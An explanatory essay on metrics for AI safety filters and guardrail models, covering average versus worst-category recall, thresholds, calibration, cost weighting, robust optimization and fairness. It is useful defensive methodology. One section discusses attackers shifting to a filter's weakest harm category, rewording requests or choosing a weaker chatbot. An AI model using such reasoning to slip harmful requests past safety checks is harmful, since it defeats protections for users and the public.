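# Average Accuracy or Worst-Category Recall: What a Safety System Should Optimize

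## Safety systems, harm categories and the scores used to judge them

A safety system is any automated part of an AI product that blocks, flags or refuses harmful content or requests. Chatbots and social networks run these systems on more messages and posts than staff could read. The systems let some harmful items through and stop some harmless ones, and their error rates vary by kind of harm. A filter may catch nearly every insult and still miss most requests for help with a weapon. Because weapons requests are much rarer than insults, missing them barely lowers the filter's average score. Developers therefore have to choose whether to tune a system for its average performance, for the kind of harm it handles worst, or for some other target. The choice depends on what the scores measure, and several of them measure less than their names suggest.

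### Classifiers, guardrail models and trained refusals

A moderation classifier takes text or an image and returns a score for each kind of harm it covers. OpenAI offers one free to developers. It returns an overall yes-or-no flag and, for each kind of harm, a separate flag and a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when the model is more confident. OpenAI's developer guide, *Moderation*, shows the output for a single frame from a war film: 0.86 for violence, 0.38 for graphic violence and close to zero for the rest. Only the violence category is flagged. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as a decision to block, so one application might hide the picture while another might send it to a human reviewer or leave it alone.

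A guardrail model is a separate classifier, often itself a language model, that labels a prompt or response safe or unsafe. Developers can define these labels in ordinary English. For example, the instruction in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) defines an unsafe prompt as one that requests or encourages harmful, illegal, abusive or dangerous actions, and tells the model to give a one-word verdict and then copy out the offending phrases. Developers can use a guardrail model to check the user's prompt before the main model processes it, or the reply before the user sees it. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic language models, describes some guardrail models that also have a middle label, "controversial", and may attach a harm category to anything they do not label safe.

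In trained refusal, developers train the main model itself to decline harmful requests, often using human judgements of its answers, rather than adding a second program. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) treats guardrail models as a supplement to this training, which is expensive and often requires a lot of human data, whereas an external model can enforce a policy without changing the main one.

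Refusals also come in degrees. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* mentions partial or high-level answers in place of unsafe detail, and Anthropic has a less capable model answer some queries sent to its Fable 5 model. Evaluators mostly reduce this to two yes-or-no judgments, whether the item was harmful and whether the system stepped in. Anthropic reported both kinds of failure for its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, which rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects but gave undesirable responses to single-turn harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

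### How a policy divides up harm

A harm category is one class of prohibited content in a policy, such as self-harm, harassment or weapons. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists 13 for the company's moderation classifier. Several are subcategories of others. Harassment has one for threats of violence, and self-harm has one for stated intent to hurt oneself and another for instructions. Whoever writes the policy decides where to draw the lines between categories. For example, abuse that targets people for their religion or caste counts as hate, but the same abuse aimed at chess players counts as harassment. Advice on shoplifting is "illicit", and illicit advice that also refers to violence or getting a weapon is "illicit/violent".

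Choi and colleagues also used 13 categories, though not the same 13, and their method shows how much judgement labelling involves. Three language models from different companies each assigned a category to every item. The team kept an item only if at least two models agreed on the exact category, so it discarded items that all three considered unsafe but placed in different categories. This rule removed 4.8% of the examples the team had generated for finance, medicine and law. Some harm is also hard to recognise without specialist knowledge. One of their examples is a request for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset evaluations. A haircut is a reduction in an asset's assumed value to allow for risk, so the request may be an attempt to misrepresent a company's finances, and a general-purpose guardrail model could easily miss it.

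### Four outcomes and the scores built from them

A yes-or-no decision about an item can turn out in four ways. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* explains them with a spam filter. Spam that lands in the spam folder is a true positive (TP), and spam that reaches the inbox is a false negative (FN), or miss. A legitimate email in the spam folder is a false positive (FP), or false alarm, and a legitimate email in the inbox is a true negative (TN). For a safety system, read "harmful" in place of "spam". The usual scores are ratios of these four counts:

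- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / all items, the share of all decisions that are right.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of truly harmful items that the system catches.
- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless items that the system wrongly flags.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged items that are truly harmful.
- F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

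The harmonic mean of precision and recall stays near the lower of the two when they are far apart, so high recall cannot make up for very low precision.

Suppose that two filters, A and B, screen the same 100,000 chatbot prompts, of which 2,000 are harmful: 1,700 harassment, 280 self-harm and 20 weapons. The base rate, the share of all items that are truly harmful, is 2%. Filter A has a recall of 0.95 for harassment, 0.80 for self-harm and 0.30 for weapons. Filter B has a recall of 0.85 for all three categories. Each filter wrongly flags 1,000 of the 98,000 harmless prompts.

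| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment caught (of 1,700) | 1,615 | 1,445 |
| Self-harm caught (of 280) | 224 | 238 |
| Weapons caught (of 20) | 6 | 17 |
| All harmful prompts caught (of 2,000) | 1,845 | 1,700 |
| Harmful prompts missed | 155 | 300 |
| Harmless prompts wrongly flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Accuracy | 98.85% | 98.70% |
| False positive rate | 1.02% | 1.02% |
| Precision | 0.65 | 0.63 |
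| Recall, all harm pooled | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| F1 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Mean of the three category recalls | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Worst-category recall | 0.30 | 0.85 |

Filter A scores higher than Filter B on accuracy, precision, pooled recall and F1, and it misses about half as many harmful prompts. Its whole lead comes from harassment, where it catches 170 more prompts. Filter B catches 14 more self-harm prompts. Filter A also misses 14 of the 20 weapons prompts, while Filter B misses 3, and those 11 extra misses lower Filter A's accuracy by about a hundredth of a percentage point.

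### Pooled averages, category averages and the worst category

The last rows of the table differ from the others because they use a different kind of average. A pooled, or micro, average counts every harmful prompt once, so harassment, with 85% of the harmful prompts here, carries 85% of the weight in pooled recall. A per-category, or macro, average is the plain mean of the recall in each category, so 20 weapons prompts count as much as 1,700 harassment prompts. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) shows that when a classifier sorts items into classes, its macro recall is the accuracy it would have if every class were equally common.

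Macro recall is still an average, so it can hide a weak class. Opitz reanalysed a 2017 competition in which 37 systems sorted tweets into positive, negative and neutral. The organizers ranked the systems by macro recall, and two tied for first place at 68.1%, each with a recall of about 51% in its weakest class. The fifth-place system scored 66.9%, but it would have ranked above both winners on weakest-class recall, which was at least 64%. It also had the highest accuracy of the top eight.

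Worst-category recall is the lowest recall in any harm category. Opitz also describes geometric and harmonic means of the class recalls, which give low values more weight and so lie between the plain mean and the minimum. Filter A has a plain mean of 0.68, a geometric mean of 0.61, a harmonic mean of 0.53 and a minimum of 0.30. Filter B has equal recalls, so all four scores are 0.85.

Worst-category recall depends heavily on how the policy divides harms into categories. If the policy combined self-harm and weapons into one "physical danger" category, Filter A would catch 230 of its 300 prompts, and the filter's worst-category recall would rise from 0.30 to 0.77 without any change to the filter. Small categories also make the score noisy. With 20 weapons prompts, each prompt changes the category's recall by five percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval around 6 catches out of 20 runs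 from roughly 0.15 to 0.52. The category with the lowest recall may therefore be a small one that scored low by chance. Google cautions that recall means little when there are only one or two positive examples, and a finely divided policy can easily leave a test set with categories that small.

### What a low base rate does to the scores

When harmful items are rare, accuracy mostly reflects how many harmless items a filter leaves alone. A filter that flags nothing would score 98.00% on these 100,000 prompts, because 98,000 of them are harmless. Filters A and B beat it by less than one percentage point. A filter's accuracy exceeds that of no filter by (TP − FP) / all items, so a filter with more false positives than true positives is less accurate than no filter. If Filter B wrongly flagged 2,000 harmless prompts instead of 1,000, its accuracy would drop to 97.70%, below that of no filter,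 although it would still stop 1,700 harmful prompts.

Precision also falls when harmful items are rarer. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives the example of a classifier with a recall of 68% and a false positive rate of 4%, applied at the same threshold to two populations. Its precision is 94.4% where half the cases are positive and 47.2% where 5% are positive, while F1 falls from 79.1% to 55.7%. Recall and the false positive rate don't change, because recall is calculated only from harmful items and the false positive rate only from harmless ones. An F1 score from a test set that is half harmful therefore predicts F1 on live traffic poorly.

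In live use, base rates can be much lower than 5%. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Suppose Filter A, with its self-harm recall of 0.80 and false positive rate of 1.02%, had to find those messages. Of 100,000 messages, about 50 would show such signs. The filter would catch 40 of them and flag some 1,020 others, so fewer than 4% of its flags would be right. OpenAI compares detecting such rare messages to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It concludes that useful recall requires tolerating some false positives.

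### Thresholds, and why recall needs a limit on false positives

The system flags an item when the classifier's score for it is above a threshold, and developers can adjust the tolerance by moving that threshold. In Google's example, a model scores two emails at 0.99 and 0.51. A threshold of 0.5 sends both to the spam folder, while a threshold of 0.95 sends only the first. Raising the threshold tends to cut false alarms and add misses, and lowering it does the reverse. If a classifier scores each category separately, as OpenAI's does, developers can also set a threshold for each one. The owner of a filter like A could lower only the weapons threshold and accept more false alarms in that category.

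A lower weapons threshold flags more harmless prompts. How many more depends on how well the scores separate harmful prompts from harmless ones that resemble them. For this reason, the training data for *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a guardrail model, separates everyday harmless requests from those that share the topic, vocabulary or form of a harmful request and differ only in intent. A lower threshold will probably flag the second kind first.

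Precision and recall change with the classifier's threshold, so evaluators sometimes summarize them over all thresholds as the area under the precision-recall curve. OpenAI's moderation classifier scores from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. Some of that spread may only reflect how common each category was in the test data, since the measure's baseline equals that frequency, as Baygin and colleagues point out.

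At the bottom of the scale, the system flags every prompt. Recall is then 1.00 in every category, but the chatbot is useless because the system blocks all 98,000 harmless prompts along with the 2,000 harmful ones. Precision and accuracy are both 2%. Any developer can meet a recall target this way, whether it is for the average or the worst category, so the target is only meaningful with a limit on false positives. Researchers often include such a limit when they compare detectors. For example, *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compares detectors of harmful prompts with a model's own refusals at the same false-positive rate. Filters A and B likewise have 1,000 false positives each, so the comparison depends only on which harmful prompts each filter misses.

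Filter B catches 170 fewer cases of harassment than Filter A, but 14 more of self-harm and 11 more of weapons. Whether that is a good exchange depends on what a safety system should optimize: the pooled score, the worst category, or a target that combines them or weighs one harm against another. People must also settle who should decide: the developer, the customer who deploys the system, the public or a regulator. Researchers often choose a metric by default. Opitz read 42 overview papers from recent language-processing competitions and found that 73.8% gave no argument for their choice of metric or only appealed to standard practice.

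## What each objective assumes about costs and about who sends requests

Choosing between Filter A and Filter B requires deciding how bad each kind of mistake is. The standard method in decision theory is to assign every mistake a cost and take the action with the lowest expected cost, which is the average over everything that might be true. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) works this out for classifiers. The costs can be money, but Elkan also mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness. Accuracy, F1 and worst-category recall involve no explicit costs, but optimizing any of them still trades some mistakes against others at a definite rate.

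### Turning costs into a threshold

Take a prompt that is harmful with probability p. If the filter flags it, there is a 1 − p chance of a false alarm, which costs C_FP. If the filter lets it through, there is a chance p of a miss, which costs C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

and solving for p gives the threshold:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Correct decisions cost nothing in this version. If they have a cost, such as a reviewer's time for every correct flag, C_FP and C_FN stand for the extra cost of a wrong decision over a correct one.

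The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. It is 0.5 if they are equally bad, 0.1 if a miss is nine times as bad, and 0.01 if a miss is 99 times as bad. So a filter can be right to block a prompt that is probably harmless. In Elkan's example, a bank can similarly be right to decline a large card payment that is probably legitimate. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a safety test for Southeast Asian languages, describes 0.5 as the usual threshold for guardrail models. If scores are calibrated, a threshold of 0.5 treats a missed weapons request as no worse than a blocked homework question. Maximizing accuracy has the same effect because accuracy counts all errors equally.

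Misses are worse in some categories than in others, so each category gets its own threshold. *From Data to Decision* (2025), a paper on failures in optical networks, describes how to treat each class as a separate yes-or-no question with its own costs for a miss and a false alarm. A developer might judge a harassment miss to be as bad as one false alarm, a self-harm miss as bad as nine and a weapons miss as bad as 99. The thresholds would then be 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01. The cost of a false alarm can vary too. Wrongly blocking someone who is looking for help with suicidal thoughts is probably worse than wrongly blocking a rude joke.

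Separate thresholds are an approximation when a prompt could belong to more than one category. Suppose a prompt has a 30% chance of being harassment, an 8% chance of being self-harm and a 62% chance of being harmless. Both harm probabilities are below their thresholds, so the filter passes the prompt. But the expected cost of passing it is 0.30 × 1 + 0.08 × 9 = 1.02 false alarms, against 0.62 for flagging it. The exact rule adds up the expected costs of passing the prompt over all categories, then compares the total with the expected cost of flagging it.

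Not every guardrail model allows this. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), which presents a guardrail platform with an adjustable threshold, criticizes the rival model Qwen3Guard for not letting developers tune its sensitivity continuously or adapt it to each category.

### When scores are not probabilities

The threshold rule needs calibrated scores. For example, about one in ten of the prompts that score 0.1 should be harmful. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) warns that fixed cost thresholds don't guarantee a particular error rate when calibration is poor. Calibration is often poor in moderation. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose language models as moderators on about 1,400 items and found all six overconfident. Hu then fitted a temperature for each model, a single number that pulls extreme scores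 towards 0.5. This cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

The correction didn't change any decision in Hu's test, where the models chose the likelier label. It would change many decisions at a cost-based threshold. The most overconfident model, Llama-3.1-8B, needed a temperature of 9.0, which turns a prompt's raw score of 0.001 into about 0.32. At a threshold of 0.1, a filter would pass that prompt on its raw score but block it on its corrected score.

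Base rates cause a further problem. About half of Hu's items were harmful, as in many safety tests, but harmful prompts are much rarer in live traffic. Under Elkan's formula for converting probabilities from one base rate to another, a calibrated score of 0.90 on a half-harmful test set corresponds to a probability of 0.16 in traffic where 2% of prompts are harmful, and a score of 0.50 corresponds to 0.02. A developer who keeps the balanced test's 0.5 threshold for such traffic therefore acts as if a miss were 49 times as bad as a false alarm, probably without meaning to.

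A guardrail model can accurately tell harmful prompts from harmless ones and still give unreliable confidence scores. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate guardrail models tested but had less reliable confidence scores. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which a guardrail model that reasons before giving its verdict puts 99.8% of its scores at zero or one, leaving almost no room to adjust the threshold. When false positives are limited to 1%, the model keeps only about a tenth of its recall.

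### Severity weights for Filters A and B

With equal false alarms, Filter B misses 170 more harassment prompts than Filter A, but 14 fewer self-harm prompts and 11 fewer weapons prompts. Let h, s and w be the severity weights, the cost of one miss in each category. Filter A is better only if

170h > 14s + 11w

With equal weights, A wins by 170 to 25. If harassment and self-harm misses are equally bad, B wins once a weapons miss is more than about 14 times as bad (156 / 11 = 14.2). If self-harm and weapons misses are equally bad, B wins once each is more than 6.8 times as bad as a harassment miss.

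Published severity weights fall on both sides of these limits. *Which one is more toxic?* (2022) gives severely toxic comments a weight of 12, threats 8, insults 6 and ordinary toxicity 4. The widest ratio is three to one, so A would win easily even if self-harm and weapons misses got the top weight and harassment misses the bottom one. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a test of medical AI, weights mild, moderate and severe harms 1, 8 and 24. If harassment, self-harm and weapons get those weights in that order, B wins by 376 to 170. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026), a test of voice agents, weights life safety at 10, fraud at 5, privacy at 2 and minor service problems at 1. If self-harm and weapons count as life safety, B wins when harassment is weighted 1 and A wins when it is weighted 2.

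Nobody designed these scales for chatbot filters, and it isn't clear that they measure how bad the harms are. *First, do NOHARM* chose its multipliers by searching for values that kept the ranking of models stable. Stability is a sensible property for a benchmark, but it doesn't show that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one. The people harassed, the customers blocked and the developer might also assign quite different numbers to the same harms.

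Using one weight per category also hides differences within the category. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) grades unsafe replies on four levels, by the severity and likelihood of the harm. If Filter A's 14 missed weapons prompts were about knives and Filter B's three were about nerve agents, counting every miss equally would favour the wrong filter.

The base rate can matter as much as the weights. Hu compares moderators by expected cost per item, which is the base rate times the miss rate times the cost of a miss, plus the share of harmless items times the false positive rate, with a false alarm costing 1. Among six open models, Hu finds that OLMo-2-7B has the lowest cost when at most 5% of content is harmful, even though it misses 54% of harmful items, because it raises few false alarms. But Hu doesn't consider the option of flagging nothing. At a base rate of 2% and equal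 costs for misses and false alarms, OLMo costs 0.107 per item, the more sensitive Qwen2.5-32B costs 0.184, and flagging nothing costs 0.020. Flagging nothing has the lowest cost of the three until a miss is about ten times as bad as a false alarm, and after that Qwen does. With Hu's error rates, OLMo never has the lowest cost of the three at any base rate or cost of a miss.

### The exchange rate hidden in F1

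F1 has no parameter for weighting misses against false alarms, but maximizing it implicitly sets that weight. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that, with calibrated scores, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the best F1 the classifier can reach.

F1 equals 2TP divided by the number of harmful prompts plus the number of flagged prompts. Flagging one more prompt, with probability p of being harmful, adds 2p to the numerator on average and exactly 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 if 2p is greater than the current F1. So flagging prompts from the highest score down raises F1 until p falls to F1/2.

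If 0.76 is the best F1 that Filter A can reach, its threshold is 0.38. By the cost rule, that threshold is right when a miss is as bad as 0.62 / 0.38, or about 1.6, false alarms. Pooled F1 applies this same ratio to a missed insult and a missed weapons request. The ratio also depends on how good the classifier is. At a best F1 of 0.50, a miss counts as much as three false alarms, and at 0.90 only 1.2. Improving the classifier therefore makes each remaining miss count for less, though it is hard to see why the harm done by a miss should depend on the classifier's quality.

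How F1 weighs false alarms against misses also depends on the other prompts in the batch. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, a classifier should flag an item with a 10% probability if no other item in the batch has a higher one. In a large batch where every other item has a 50% probability, the best F1 is about 2/3 and the threshold is half that, 1/3, so the classifier should not flag the same item.

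Developers do set thresholds this way. *FlexGuard* (2026), for example, picks the threshold with the highest F1 by default when it has labelled examples to tune on. *SEA-SafeguardBench* found that F1 peaked at a threshold of about 0.1 for two fine-tuned guardrail models, ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B. If the models' scores were calibrated, the best F1 would be only about 0.2. More likely, the scores are too low for how often the prompts are harmful.

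Maximizing macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each category, sets each category's threshold at half its best F1. Weak categories get low thresholds because the classifier is bad at them, whether or not the harm is serious. Lipton and colleagues prove that if the scores carry no information, the best policy for F1 is to flag everything. They saw this happen with 26,853 subject labels for medical articles. The threshold for "Humans" was 0.458. For "Platypus", which the model could hardly predict, it was 0.0002, and the system attached several such rare labels to more than a third of all test articles. A safety system tuned this way could block a large share of harmless prompts because of a category it can't detect.

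### The worst mix and the worst category

Average-loss training minimizes the mean loss for one fixed mix of examples. In distributionally robust optimization (DRO), developers choose a set of mixes that the system might face and minimize the expected loss under the worst of them. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, warn that a very broad set can lead to overly pessimistic models, tuned for implausible mixes.

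Group DRO uses a narrower set. The developer divides the data into groups, and the set contains every possible mixture of them:

minimize, over models, the maximum over mixtures q of (q₁L₁ + q₂L₂ + … + qₘLₘ)

Here L₁ to Lₘ are the model's average losses in the m groups, and the shares q₁ to qₘ add up to 1. A weighted average can't be larger than its largest entry, so the worst mixture puts all its weight on the group with the highest loss. The objective therefore reduces to minimizing that group's loss.

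Filter A's miss rates are 0.05, 0.20 and, for weapons, 0.70. Its overall miss rate is 0.078 with the present mix of harmful prompts, but would be 0.70 if every harmful prompt were about weapons. Filter B's is 0.15 whatever the mix. Judging by the worst category therefore means judging A as if weapons made up all the harmful prompts instead of 1% of them. B would miss fewer prompts than A at a much smaller share, anything above about 12.5%, if the other two categories stayed in their present proportions to each other.

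That figure is equivalent to the severity weight of 14, because counting each of the 20 weapons prompts 14.2 times gives weapons 12.5% of the total weight. Someone who prefers B may believe that weapons misses are very bad or that weapons requests will become much more common. Both beliefs have the same effect on the calculation, and neither requires looking only at the worst category.

Group DRO doesn't account for severity unless the developer builds it into the loss. If a filter did worst on shoplifting advice, all the training effort would go there. In the experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, the groups cover every possible label, so a model that always gives the same answer does badly on at least one group. For the same reason, a safety filter needs harmless prompts as a group. But the objective then treats a 10% false positive rate as no worse than a 10% miss rate. A filter with 10%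 error in every group would score better than Filter B, whose worst error is 15%, even though it would catch only 100 more harmful prompts than Filter B and block 8,800 more harmless ones.

### Between the average and the minimum

The generalized mean, or power mean, gives low scores extra weight without ignoring the rest. It raises each category's recall to a power, averages the results, and takes the corresponding root. A power of 1 gives the plain mean, a power of −1 gives the harmonic mean, and the result approaches the minimum as the power becomes more negative. With a power of −5, Filter A scores 0.37 and Filter B scores 0.85. Raising A's weapons recall from 0.30 to 0.40 would lift its score to 0.49, while perfect recall for harassment and self-harm would still leave it at 0.37.

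Jigsaw, a Google unit, used this power in a public competition on detecting toxic comments. Its groups were nine identities that comments mention, such as Muslim or female, not harm categories. Jain, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *MAFIA*, explain the problem with the sentence "I am a gay man", which some classifiers flagged as toxic because so many toxic comments mention gay people. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, had proposed measuring such errors with the AUC, the probability that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one. They calculate three versions for each identity:

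- Subgroup AUC compares toxic and harmless comments that all mention the identity.
- BPSN AUC compares harmless comments that mention it with toxic ones that don't. It is low when the classifier is too suspicious of the identity.
- BNSP AUC compares toxic comments that mention it with harmless ones that don't. It is low when the classifier overlooks abuse of the group.

The competition took the power mean of each of the three versions of the AUC over the nine identities, with a power of −5, as *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Model Bias* (2019) describes. The final score was the average of those three means and the AUC on the whole test set.

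How close this comes to a worst-group score depends on how far the weakest group falls below the others. If eight identities have an AUC of 0.95 and one has 0.80, the power mean is 0.92 and the plain mean is 0.93, so the power mean barely reflects the weak group. The power of −5 changes Filter A's score substantially only because 0.30 is so far below its other recalls. Borkan and colleagues had themselves argued that any single metric was likely to hide important differences between groups and recommended looking at several together, but a competition has to rank its entries.

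Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure that comes from finance, limits how far the mix can shift. *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) defines it for groups as the worst expected loss when no group's share can grow beyond 1/α times its normal size. At α = 1 the mix can't change, so CVaR is the ordinary average. A small enough α gives the single worst group. (*Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (2023) numbers the scale the other way, from 0 for the average to 1 for the maximum.) For Filters A and B, starting from the present mix of harmful prompts, the results are:

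| Largest growth allowed in any category's share | Filter A, worst miss rate | Filter B, worst miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 2 times | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| 5 times | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| 10 times | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 100 times | 0.70 | 0.15 |

B becomes the better filter at a growth limit of about 3.6 times, mostly because self-harm's share can grow from 14% to about half. Weapons requests still make up less than 4%. CVaR gives little protection to a very rare category unless the limit is very loose. Its advantage is that the developer has to state how much the mix of requests might change, which people can check against past traffic.

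### Recall floors and a cap on false positives

A developer who can't put a number on the harm of a missed weapons request may still be willing to require that the filter catch at least 80% of them. This is a recall floor, a minimum that a category must reach before the developer optimizes anything else. The statistical framework for it is Neyman–Pearson classification, which in its two-class form minimizes one kind of error while keeping the other below a set limit. *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning* (Tian and Feng, 2021) extends this to many classes by minimizing a weighted sum of errors, with a separate limit for each class that needs one.

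Suppose the developer requires a recall of 0.80 in every category and at most 1,000 false positives. Only Filter B qualifies. If the required recall for weapons were 0.30, both filters would qualify and A would have the higher pooled recall. If it were 0.90, neither would qualify. With a cap on false positives, there may be no filter that meets every requirement. Tian and Feng point out that a problem with limits on several classes may have no solution, and they design their algorithms to detect this.

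A recall floor also implies costs for errors. Tian and Feng show that, under certain conditions, a problem with error limits has the same solution as a problem with error costs, where each limit that affects the solution adds to the cost of errors in its class. To reach the floor, a developer may have to accept 100 more false alarms for each of the last few weapons prompts caught. A developer who thinks that trade absurd should lower the floor.

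Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, argue that average error is often the wrong target for a guardrail model, because a missed attack can expose the whole system while a false alarm mostly makes it less useful. They keep the share of missed attacks below a chosen level and let through as much harmless traffic as possible. Because many hosted models return no usable scores, they vary the model's written instructions instead of a threshold. But a limit on misses pooled across categories can favour the filter with the weak category. With a limit of 10%, Filter A passes with a miss rate of 7.8% and Filter B fails with 15%, although A misses most weapons requests.

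Proving that a filter meets a floor takes more examples than rare categories usually have. Jawad and colleagues accept a set of instructions only if a statistical upper bound on its miss rate, not just the observed rate, is below the limit. With the same kind of bound at 95% confidence, a filter that caught 20 out of 20 weapons prompts could have a true miss rate as high as 14%, so 20 examples cannot establish a floor of 0.90. Establishing that floor takes at least 29 examples with no misses, or 53 if the developer checks 13 categories at once and corrects for the number of tests. Filter B's 17 catches out of 20 support a floor of only about 0.66.

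### Do attackers look for the weakest category?

A common argument for worst-category recall, which doesn't depend on severity, is that past traffic is a poor guide to future traffic because attackers choose what to send. They will find and use the category the filter handles worst, so the filter is only as good as its recall on that category. If this is right, the worst mixture in group DRO is a forecast of future traffic, and the developer can learn very little from the 1% share of weapons requests.

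The argument holds when one kind of harm can serve the attacker's purpose as well as another. A fraudster may not care whether the money comes from fake invoices, romance scams or stolen passwords. If the filter stops 95% of requests for two of these and 30% for the third, the fraudster will move to the third, and the average over last month's requests will overstate the protection. The same applies to someone who wants to hurt people and would accept a gun, a bomb or a poison.

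People mostly don't switch between the categories of Filters A and B to exploit a weak spot. A person who wants to insult a former partner has no use for instructions for making a weapon, however easy they are to get. Someone in despair who asks about ways to die isn't testing the filter and won't switch to harassment just because the filter is weaker there. The number of these requests doesn't depend on the filter's weak spots, so the developer can estimate it from traffic and use expected cost with severity weights.

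Attackers can, however, switch chatbots without changing their aims. Hu acknowledges that published error rates could help an adversary find a moderator that under-flags a particular harm. People who want weapons could then choose the chatbot that uses Filter A. On the earlier figures, and counting all misses equally, weapons requests would have to rise from 20 to about 284 before A missed more prompts than B. A chatbot that becomes known for this weakness could see that fourteenfold rise, though this is less likely if nobody outside the company can tell which filter it uses.

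An attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible will consider both how much harm a request could do and its chance of getting through. Equal recall is therefore not the best defence, even when attackers can switch between categories. If a poison would do five times as much harm as a gun, the filter should miss poison requests a fifth as often. The greatest risk is in the category with the highest product of severity and miss rate, which may not be the one with the lowest recall.

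Attackers can also reword a request and try again. If Filter B had an independent 85% chance of catching each attempt, someone who tried five times would get at least one weapons prompt through 56% of the time. Against Filter A, they would almost always succeed. Real attempts are not independent, since a filter that caught one wording will often catch the next, and a developer can suspend an account after repeated flags. Still, B protects less against a persistent attacker than its recall suggests. Against such attackers, the wording a filter catches least often within a category may matter more than the category it catches least often, and recall measured on ordinary prompts doesn't show how well the filter catches that wording.

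## Fairness criteria and the ethics of helping the worst off

One reason to care about the worst category is that attackers can choose it, and another is fairness. If a filter stops nearly all the abuse aimed at some people but little of the harm done to others, those others seem to count for less. Machine learning researchers have turned such complaints into exact fairness criteria, usually for groups such as defendants of different races or patients of different sexes. Philosophers and economists had already debated the underlying principles for decades.

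### Equal error rates

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) defines two of the best-known criteria. Equalized odds requires a classifier to have the same recall and the same false positive rate in every group, while equal opportunity requires only the same recall. In lending, for example, equal opportunity means that people who would repay a loan are equally likely to get one whatever their group. A perfect classifier meets both criteria, but so does one that flags everything or nothing. If harm categories count as groups, Filter B satisfies equal opportunity because its recall is 0.85 in each, and Filter A doesn't.

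Even when a filter has equal error rates across groups, its flags can be more reliable in one group than in another. Suppose a health-advice chatbot has a filter that looks for signs of suicidal intent. Such signs appear in 200 of 1,000 messages from teenagers and 50 of 1,000 from adults. The filter catches 80% of these messages in both groups and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, so it satisfies equalized odds. It flags 240 messages from teenagers, and 160 of those flags (67%) are right. It flags 135 from adults, and 40 of those (30%) are right.

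Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that no adjustment can remove this conflict while the base rates differ. In the terms used here, her equation is

false positive rate = [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × recall

The base rate times recall gives the true positives as a share of all messages. Multiplying that share by (1 − precision) / precision gives the false positives as a share of all messages, and dividing by the share of harmless messages gives the false positive rate. Two groups with the same precision and recall but different base rates must therefore have different false positive rates. For the filter to get 67% of the adults' flags right without losing recall, it could wrongly flag only 20 of their 950 harmless messages, or 2.1%, compared with 10% for teenagers.

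Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. The company behind COMPAS replied, also correctly, that a high-risk rating was right equally often for both groups. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Given those rates, equal precision and equal recall would require a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants.

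Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) prove a similar result for the scores themselves in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They consider three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, harmful cases have the same average score in both groups, and harmless cases have the same average score in both groups. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, and they can hold approximately only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

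The health chatbot example shows why. Calibrated scores in a group add up to the number of harmful messages in it, so the teenagers' scores add up to 200. If their harmful messages average 0.80, those messages account for 160 of the total, and the remaining 40 is spread over 800 harmless messages, an average of 0.05. The adults' scores add up to 50. If their harmful messages also average 0.80, those account for 40, and the remaining 10 is spread over 950 harmless messages, an average of about 0.01. Harmless messages from teenagers therefore score about five times as high as harmless messages from adults, even though the scores are calibrated for both groups.

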